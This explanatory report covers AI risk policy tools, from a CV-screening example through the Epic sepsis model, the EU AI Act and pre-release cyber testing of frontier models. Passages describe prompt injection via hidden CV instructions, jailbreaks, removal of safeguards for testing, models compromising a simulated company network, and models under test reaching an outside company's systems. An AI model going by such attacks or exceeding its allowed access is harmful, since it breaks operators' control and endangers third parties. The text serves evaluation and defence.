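# Safety testing, privacy safeguards and bias audits as policy tools against identified AI risks

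## What it means to avoid an identified AI risk

Much of AI policy works by describing a harm in advance and then requiring someone to show that an AI system avoids it. Governments and companies mainly use three tools for this. Safety tests look for failures and dangerous uses, privacy safeguards limit the personal information a system takes in and reveals, and bias audits compare its results for different groups. All three depend on someone being able to say what would count as the harm and how to look for it. A possible harm that meets this condition is an identified risk, while one whose form, cause or likelihood isn't yet known well enough to write a test for it is an undefined risk.

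Suppose a retail chain receives 6,000 job applications a year. Its recruiters cannot read them all carefully, so the chain buys a screening program from a software company. The program scores each CV, passes the higher-scoring ones to a recruiter and rejects the rest. The software company is the developer because it built the system, perhaps on top of a general-purpose model such as a large language model. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system on other people. The applicants did not choose the program or its settings, but they bear most of the harm if it works badly.

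### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers have long distinguished between hazards, hazardous events and risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers of advanced AI should argue that their systems are safe, takes these terms from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

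Suppose the developer trained the screening program on ten years of hiring decisions in which managers seldom hired women as supervisors. That pattern in the data is a hazard. The hazardous event occurs when the program scores a well-qualified woman below the cut-off, and the harm is that she does not get the job. Distinguishing the three is useful because people can intervene at each stage. The developer can remove the pattern, a recruiter can catch the bad score, and a court can compensate the applicant.

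Definitions of "hazard" vary a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, so the term includes the hazardous event itself. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm. Under either definition, a hazard can exist in a system for years without harming anyone.

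What it means to avoid a risk depends on what counts as harm. Safety engineering originally dealt with physical and environmental damage and has only recently included some psychological harm. The OECD's definition of an incident, quoted by the website beSpacific, is broader. It includes violations of human rights and of laws protecting workers, as well as injury, property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the narrower definition, a hiring program would have almost no harms to avoid, because being turned down for a job doesn't cause physical injury.

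Organisations often score risks to compare them. In its playbook for managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the typical method, which is to multiply likelihood by impact, or combine the two in words, and place the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. Suppose 2,000 of the chain's applicants each year are qualified and the program wrongly rejects one in ten of them, or 200 a year. Suppose also that a break-in exposes all 6,000 files once in 50 years, an average of 120 files a year. Both risks are now yearly counts, but somebody still has to judge how bad a lost job is compared with an exposed file.

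### Risk, uncertainty and harms nobody has thought of

The once-in-50-years figure is somewhat doubtful because nobody has 50 years of records on break-ins at AI screening companies. Wrongful rejections are easier to estimate, because thousands of similar applications pass through the program and the chain can have recruiters reread a sample of them.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight argued that everyday talk of risk covers two very different things. He used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Later in the book, he classified probabilities by how people arrive at them. People can calculate the odds for a perfect die, but insurers have to count past fires to estimate the chance that a building will burn. When counting makes losses predictable enough, a business can treat them as a fixed cost. A champagne producer,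 for example, loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and adds the loss to the price. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory cannot rely on counting, because too few cases are similar. The manufacturer makes an estimate anyway, and may even express its reliability as a fraction, but Knight thought it badly misleading to treat that fraction as an objective probability.

Wrongful rejections resemble Knight's champagne bottles because their frequency can be measured. The break-in is closer to his factory example, where the likelihood has to be estimated. Knight said the difference is one of degree, and good records of break-ins at similar firms would make their likelihood easier to measure. A risk score can hide the difference, because NIST's method accepts both measured and estimated likelihoods and an "amber" rating doesn't show which was used.

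Beyond both lie harms that nobody has thought of. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, follows the legal scholar Julia Black in separating known knowns, which people can quantify, from known unknowns, which are uncertainties, and from unknown unknowns. For some AI systems, Fry argues, both the harms and their probabilities belong in the last group. (An example is hard to give, for the obvious reason.)

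An identified risk need not be measurable in Knight's sense. Nobody knows how often a break-in will happen, but anyone can describe one, and the developer can hire people to attempt it. Safety testing, privacy safeguards and bias audits can therefore address a harm whose odds are unknown, provided someone has described it first.

### Six steps from a named harm to an enforced duty

All three tools rely on the same six steps: naming the harm, choosing a measure, setting a threshold, gathering evidence, acting on the result, and enforcing the duty to act. Other accounts divide the work differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists four components: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. Black and Robert Baldwin, whose scheme Fry summarises, give regulators five tasks: defining to whom or what a risk exists, deciding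 how much of it is tolerable, assessing it, sorting it into a category, and tying the categories to institutions and resources. The six-step version makes choosing a measure a separate step because changing the measure can turn a pass into a fail.

To avoid an identified AI risk, a company has to name the harm specifically enough to test for it. "The program is biased" is too vague, but a person could check whether the program passes qualified women to recruiters less often than equally qualified men. Companies identify such harms by consulting experts and the people affected, working through published lists of AI risks, or mapping out how a harm could come about (threat modelling).

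The chain does not know which rejected applicants would have done the job well, so it cannot easily measure the harm as stated. A common substitute measure compares selection rates. If 3,000 men and 3,000 women apply and the program passes 1,500 of the men and 1,080 of the women, the rates are 50% and 36%. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.72.

A ratio of 0.72 does not by itself require anyone to act, so a threshold is needed. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, and by that standard the program has a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk thresholds as limits that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks and trigger particular actions when a system crosses them. It distinguishes these thresholds from risk tolerance, which is the level of risk an organisation is willing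 to accept. Companies often set their tolerance through ordinary policy and habit without writing it down, while some laws define certain risks as unacceptable and attach penalties.

Before selling the program, the developer can gather evidence by running old applications through it and counting the results. A retailer's applicants may differ from those in the developer's files, so the chain also needs to count the results for its own applicants, either in-house or through an outside auditor. One count is not enough, because AI systems may behave unexpectedly once in use, and NIST recommends monitoring them throughout their working life.

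*Clear, Compelling Arguments* sets out safety engineering's order of preference for acting on the result. The best course is to eliminate the hazard. If the program marks people down for gaps in employment, and the women in this pool have more gaps because they took time out to raise children, the developer can remove that input. Where elimination fails, the next aim is to make the harm less likely or less severe, for instance by having a recruiter read every file just below the cut-off. Some risk usually remains, and a "risk owner", the person or body responsible, must then decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. A nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, and a hiring program will always misjudge somebody. Avoiding an identified risk therefore usually means bringing it within an agreed limit and making someone answerable for what remains.

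**The duty needs enforcement**, because a company that dislikes its ratio could ignore it. The European Union's AI Act, which classes AI used in employment as high-risk, provides one example. According to Fry, the developer must put the system through a conformity assessment (a check that it meets the legal requirements), register it in an EU database and sign a declaration before it goes on the market. Authorities then monitor the market, and deployers report serious incidents. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. None of this binds the retail chain's supplier yet, because an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, the earliest of them to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

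### What each tool targets, and who must act

A safety test is a planned trial of a system against stated hazards, with a measure and a criterion for acceptable results. It targets malfunction and misuse, including failures that injure people. A screening program is unlikely to injure anyone, but it can misread an unusual CV or obey an instruction that an applicant has hidden in the text. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a weakness of this type, indirect prompt injection, which has let attackers take over a user's chatbot session and steal the conversation history. Testers often look for such weaknesses by red teaming, which means searching for inputs that make the system fail. The developer is best placed to do most of this testing before release because it has the fullest access to the system. The deployer tests the program in its own setting, and a regulator may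 demand the results.

Privacy safeguards target the exposure and misuse of personal information. Curl and Rozenshtein write that this risk arises when developers collect data to build a system, when people reveal things while using it, and when someone uses it to gather and process new information. In the hiring case, the information could come from old CVs in the training data, current applicants' files, and a search of their social media posts. Safeguards range from collecting less data to differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a computation's output. Developers and deployers both hold personal data, so both have duties, and privacy regulators oversee them.

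A bias audit measures how a system's results differ between groups of people, such as sexes or races. The harm it targets can be unintentional. In US law, disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, while disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Bias can enter through unrepresentative data, old prejudices recorded in the data, or the goal the developer set for the program. An auditor can calculate the ratios for each group from the deployer's record of who applied and who was selected, and a regulator can require the audit and penalise those who skip it.

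In practice, developers and deployers do much of this work themselves. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University compares several governance frameworks and finds that they generally make the organisations that build or use the AI responsible for managing its risks. The EU AI Act mostly does the same, but it requires an outside evaluation for AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one.

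### Duties before use and remedies after harm

Licensing and compulsory testing apply before anyone uses an AI system, while incident reports and orders to take down content come after something has gone wrong. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that legal liability works at both stages, because it compensates victims afterwards and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

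Whether to act before a harm occurs or wait for real cases depends partly on whether anyone can undo the harm. Money can partly make up for a lost job, but nobody can recall 6,000 leaked files. The choice also depends on how fast the harm happens. A break-in may be over before a regulator hears of it, while a biased hiring program does its damage over months, which leaves time to notice and correct it. Lawmakers who act early must predict the harm and may write a rule that also restricts harmless uses. If they wait, they can learn from real cases, but people will have been harmed in those cases.

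The two approaches also differ in who bears the costs first. Developers pay for testing up front and usually pass the expense on to customers. When the law waits for harm, victims bear the harm first and must then seek compensation through proceedings that can be slow, expensive and uncertain. In hiring, a rejected applicant sees only one rejection and may not know that a program made the decision. Only someone with all 6,000 results can see the ratio of 0.72, which is a strong reason to make the chain calculate it without waiting for a complaint. Curl and Rozenshtein expect that effective regulation will need some of both approaches.

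### Why one hiring program may need all three

Passing one kind of check is very little evidence that a system would pass the others. The screening program could select men and women at identical rates and still leak their home addresses. It could have excellent security and still mark women down for years spent raising children. A program with neither fault might still reject every CV saved in an unfamiliar file format.

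The same features can also contribute to several harms at once. In Curl and Rozenshtein's example of algorithmic pricing, a company charges customers different prices for the same product. Collecting the data can invade privacy, and the prices can cost people money and vary with race or religion. Similarly, a postcode on a CV reveals to the program where an applicant lives, which is personal information, and may also stand in for race.

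The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when customers use the system as intended and when someone misuses it in ways the developer could reasonably foresee. The retail chain's supplier would therefore cover hidden instructions in a CV, leaked files and the wrongful rejection of women in the same assessment.

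## Testing an AI application for safety before use

The supplier of the retail chain's screening program can test only specific questions, such as whether the program rejects qualified people because of their CV's file format, not whether it is "safe" in general. Building such a test takes a series of decisions, and each one limits what the result can prove.

### Building the test

The supplier starts by defining the program's intended use, meaning who will use it, on whom and for what decision. Suppose the program sorts English-language CVs for shop-floor and supervisor jobs, and a recruiter reads every file it passes. If a hospital later buys the same program to sort applications from nurses, it will learn very little from the supplier's test results.

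The next step is to list the hazards. In *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers without such a list test for whatever failures they happen to think of, and nobody can say which risks remain. The screening program might read a two-column CV in the wrong order or follow an instruction hidden in the text. If it runs on a large language model, it might also give the same CV different scores on different days.

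The supplier then lists the operating conditions, such as the file types, the scanned pages and the rush of applications before Christmas. Testers should also try conditions somewhat more demanding than those they expect. The Australian Government's *Statement 28* requires public agencies to feed their AI systems incorrect and harmful inputs, introduce faults on purpose and simulate extreme conditions. It recommends red teaming but doesn't require it.

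A measure lets testers count how often a hazard occurs. The effect of file format on a CV-screening program is easy to measure, because testers don't need to know who deserves the job. They save each CV in two formats and record a failure whenever the program passes one copy and rejects the other.

The supplier could draw a sample of 1,000 CVs at random from last year's applications, because engineers who choose the files themselves will probably choose tidy ones. Badagi and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure general ability, not how a model behaves on one company's data, so a high score on a public benchmark can't replace testing on this sample.

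The last decision is the acceptance criterion, the result that counts as a pass. The supplier should set this criterion before running the test, because a team that has just seen four failures will be tempted to set the limit at five. For example, the criterion might be no failures in 1,000 trials.

### What a clean result can prove

The program processes 1,000 CVs without a failure and passes the test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a program that fails on one CV in 5,000 will usually get through 1,000 without failing.

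To find how high the rate could plausibly be, call it *p*. The chance of no failure in one trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance of none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the bound is 0.3%.

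The retail chain has 6,000 applicants a year, so a failure rate of up to 0.3% means up to 18 failures a year. If the supplier's customers together run 10 million CVs through the program, the same rate means up to 30,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, because the bound is only the highest rate the test cannot rule out. To lower the bound to ten failures in 10 million, the supplier would need 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in those trials would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

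The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand CVs built from the same ten templates carry much less information than a thousand different ones. Running each CV ten times shows whether the program is consistent, but gives little evidence of how it will handle other CVs.

Deliberate misuse breaks the assumptions completely. Applicants who hide instructions in their CVs aren't a random sample, and once one finds a wording that works, others can copy it. A low failure rate on ordinary files is therefore almost irrelevant to this hazard, so testers use red teaming for it.

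### The self-driving car problem

The amount of testing needed is most discouraging when failures are rare and deadly. Kalra and Paddock calculated it for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet did no worse, its developer would have to drive it about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

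That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths. Non-fatal injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to compare the fleet's injury rate with that of human drivers.

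Ten years later, many of those miles have been driven. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had in the same areas. They had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. The company still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

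These are the company's own figures, but they follow the method of a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The comparison leaves out freeways, covers only cities that get little snow, and doesn't adjust for time of day because the human data don't allow it.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reached the same general conclusion after examining about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers had. The reduction in reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco,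 while Austin had 4% more such crashes, based on a small sample. The researchers had to judge from each crash report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, because those companies don't publish their mileage.

The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is now strong for injuries, but nearly all of it comes from carrying passengers and was not available when the service opened. Before release, the company relied on a safety case, a structured argument that lists the hazards, sets acceptance criteria and presents evidence for each. Part of that evidence can come from simulation. In Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

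### When a result doesn't transfer: the Epic sepsis model

A developer can test carefully and still get a figure that doesn't hold for its customers. The best-known example is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software used in about half of US hospitals, released the alarm in 2018. It scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes from the hospital's records. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the alarm using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

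The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the sepsis model on 38,455 patient stays at their own hospital from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alarm setting the researchers studied, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

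Part of the gap came from the choice of measure. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. One of the researchers said this analysis wasn't wrong, but he considered the definition too imprecise to be useful to patients (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used data on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so its accuracy may have partly reflected the doctor's own judgment. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before any treatment or medical test.

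The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once. The poor results were therefore not unique to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three outside studies, covering more than 900,000 cases, and finds an AUROC of 0.65.

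In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. This time the results were consistent with the developer's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic cited this study in a statement reported by Vaidya (2026), a health technology journalist, and said that its guidance to customers already recommended local validation.

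The new version still produces many false alarms. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged encounters did not involve sepsis. The score needed to reach that 60% ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. All four systems had tuned the model first, so its accuracy without tuning is unknown. Wong and colleagues also did not measure whether the alarm saves lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

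### The EU's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of testing for high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its use appears on a list. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples including robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software like the retail chain's.

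Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs, give deployers instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, which is close to the procedure described above. It doesn't set the thresholds, so a developer could satisfy the wording with a limit of one failure in a hundred or one in a million, provided it could defend the choice.

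Technical standards should fill some of that gap. If a developer follows a standard that the EU has officially adopted, the law presumes that its system meets the matching requirement. However, the standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on how a developer manages quality within its organisation, in October 2026 and are still preparing the others.

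For most listed uses, including hiring, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself and is responsible for the result if a regulator later disagrees. An outside organisation called a notified body must help assess some biometric systems, mainly where the developer hasn't fully applied official standards. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure that already applies to the product, which for many medical devices involves a notified body.

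Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker than outside assessment, and the developer knows the system best. The Epic case is a warning about self-assessment, but an outside assessor who read Epic's documents might well have accepted them, since the figures came from three sites and looked respectable. The problem was found when others ran the model again on different patients, using a different definition of sepsis. Requiring someone to repeat the test on new data probably matters more than who signs the assessment.

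The European Union postponed these duties only weeks before they were due to start for the listed uses, on 2 August 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. It moved the start for listed uses to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. The rest of the Act was not postponed, and according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the same amendment added new bans and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

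In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. The delay is easier to defend than her criticism suggests, because a developer can hardly test to a standard that doesn't exist. But only one standard had been published 14 months before the first new deadline, so the same problem could easily return in 2027.

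### Medical devices in the United States

The US has no general law like the AI Act, but it has long required review of medical devices before sale, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies that system to devices that use AI. The amount of evidence required depends on the risk. For the riskiest devices, the developer must show directly that the product is safe and effective. Most AI devices take an easier route called 510(k), in which the developer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. This often requires no new clinical trial. A device of low or moderate risk that has no such equivalent can take a third route, called De Novo.

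Hospitals adopted the first Epic sepsis model without FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can check the basis of its advice themselves. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software that raises an alarm for sepsis is not exempt. In 2024, it authorised an AI sepsis tool from the company Prenosis through the De Novo route.

Software also changes after approval, and device law was not originally designed for this. A significant change normally requires a new submission, which discourages developers from fixing or retraining a model. Since late 2022, US law has allowed developers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one and what result they will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission.

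The plan for a sepsis alarm, for example, might let each hospital retrain the model on its own records, test it on patients left out of the retraining, and switch to the new version only if the AUROC stays above 0.80 and false alarms don't increase. Switching to a different definition of sepsis would fall outside the plan and probably need a new review. Under a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, systems that keep learning after sale don't need another assessment for changes the developer specified in the original one.

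Such plans suit developers who control their own models, but a supplier that builds its CV program on another company's general-purpose model may not have that control. Badagi and colleagues warn that a cloud provider's update can change how an application behaves even when the supplier hasn't changed the code. The supplier then has to run its 1,000 trials again, because the clean results came from an earlier version of the program.

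## Testing general-purpose models before release

The supplier of the CV program can write a test because it knows what the program is for. The company that built the underlying large language model has a harder task, because customers use the same model to sort CVs, write software and ask about chest pains, and some will later use it in ways nobody at the company has imagined. There is no single set of cases from which to draw 1,000 at random, so there is no single failure rate to bound.

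Developers of general-purpose models use narrower tests that don't require them to predict what customers will want. A capability test measures whether the model could do a particular dangerous thing, such as break into a company's network, if somebody wanted it to. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get the model to do that thing with the developer's protections switched on.

A model's safeguards hardly matter until it is capable enough to help an attacker. After that, the case for releasing it depends on them. The best models are now capable enough to help with cyberattacks.

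### From a threat to a release decision

Testers begin by defining a specific threat. "Cyber risk" is too vague, because they need to say who the attacker is and how the model would help them. A capable model mostly saves a skilled criminal time, but it might give a beginner an ability they never had.

Testers next build tasks that stand in for the threat. Hacking tasks can be realistic because testers can set up working networks in a laboratory. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. Its tools include cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help.

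Biological risks are harder to test for, because nobody can responsibly let a model help make a weapon to see whether it works. Testers often use exam questions instead. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) covers practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. Expert virologists answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities correctly, and OpenAI's o3 model got 44%. That result is uncomfortable, but the test only measures how well questions are answered, and a beginner with the same model would still need equipment and practical skill.

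The testers then try to get the best possible performance out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. They give it tools, time, clear instructions and repeated attempts. They also remove its protections, because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have succeeded. OpenAI (2026) estimates its models' maximum cyber capability without the filters that normally stop customers from using them for high-risk hacking. Such testing is hazardous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of an outside company.

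The testers compare the result with a threshold. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds called "High" and "Critical". Under this framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The definition contains no numbers, so OpenAI has to judge how many systems count as "many". When it assessed GPT-6 Astra before release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level. Asking whether a level can be ruled out is a cautious approach because the developer has to show that the model is below it.

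With the protections back on, red teamers try to get past them using jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be slightly over 50%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers higher risk, so a persistent attacker might lose the account before succeeding. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show how well the safeguards work together.

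In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model to everyone, start with a few trusted partners, strengthen the safeguards and test again, or keep the model in-house. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have fewer options because users can strip out the safeguards. They have to justify release almost entirely on the grounds that the model is too weak to do much damage.

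Open-weight models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards are useful. In AISI's 2025 cyber tests, open models were six to ten months behind the best models, and the gap later narrowed. AISI doesn't treat this as a forecast of how soon open models will match the jumps that closed models made in 2026.

### A hardened company network

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts.

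AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for the models to find. AISI built it to test whether models could discover a way in by themselves, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

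AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took control in every completed run on the Zero Energy cyber range, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper, with a median of $168 and 15.4 hours per successful run, against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

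Twelve runs are enough to put a lower bound on the model's success rate, using the same method that bounded the CV program's failure rate. If the model's true success rate is *s*, the chance of 12 successes in 12 independent runs is *s*¹², which equals 5% when *s* is about 0.78. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore probably succeeds more than 78% of the time on this network and under these conditions.

The conditions are a large part of the result, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets them out:

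- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with them.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off some Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines ran without the latest security updates.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old clutter, which makes it unlike most companies' networks.
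- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The router mistake made the test easier than AISI intended, and nobody knows how the models would have done without it. But real networks also contain many mistakes their owners haven't noticed, and finding them is much of what an attacker does. The lack of defenders seems the more serious limitation, because half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given an alert security team a long time to notice something. AISI notes that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human steering it could have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

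AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the part of the definition about new strategies against hardened targets quite well, because the models received only an objective and developed new techniques. They are weaker evidence about real-world critical systems, because Zero Energy was not one.

Another evaluator, the security company Irregular, did use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". A developer who read only Irregular's tests might have placed GPT-6 Astra somewhat below the threshold that its results on AISI's range suggest it has crossed.

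### Benchmarks that measure something else

Oddly, both models did better on Irregular's hard challenges than on its medium ones, where GPT-6 Astra scored 30% and GPT-5.6 Sol 15%. There may have been too few challenges for scores to fall steadily as difficulty rose. These models may also find different challenges hard than people do, which would make the "hard" label misleading.

Psychologists have long used the term "construct validity" for whether a test's score is good evidence about the thing it is meant to measure. Unlike height, personality is hard to measure validly, and so are "reasoning" and "safety" in a language model.

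In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each benchmark, they identified the phenomenon it was supposed to measure, the task used to measure it, the scoring method and the claim its creators made. Almost every benchmark article had a weakness in at least one of these.

About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for how well models follow human values were a particular problem, since "harmlessness" means different things to different people. For example, if a benchmark measures harmlessness by counting refusals, a model that refuses every question about medicines will score very well.

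Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a no-calculator mathematics exam. It uses numbers that are easy to handle, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model copes with awkward ones. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many published claims that one model beats another could be due to chance.

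The review is limited by only moderate agreement between reviewers who read the same article. Its sample consists of academic benchmarks, most of them older than the agents now being tested, and doesn't include the private tests that companies run before a release. Still, the findings are a good reason to distrust any safety score whose name suggests a broader test than was run. Zero Energy does better than most in this respect because its task is an entire attack and AISI says plainly what the test leaves out.

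### When a model fails a dangerous task

A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can break into that network. A failed attempt is harder to interpret because it has several possible explanations, and the only reassuring one is that the model lacks the ability.

A model that can complete a dangerous task may still fail every attempt in a test by chance. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, a tester who stops after ten has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of recording a score of zero. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Those attempts would cost $16,800 at $168 each, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

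Weak elicitation is a more common worry. Testers may underestimate a model's abilities because they gave it poor tools or stopped too early. In AISI's tests, a limit of 15 hours per run would have reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 12 out of 12 to six at most. GPT-6 Astra was slower, and even a 24-hour limit would have left it with at most five successes out of 11.

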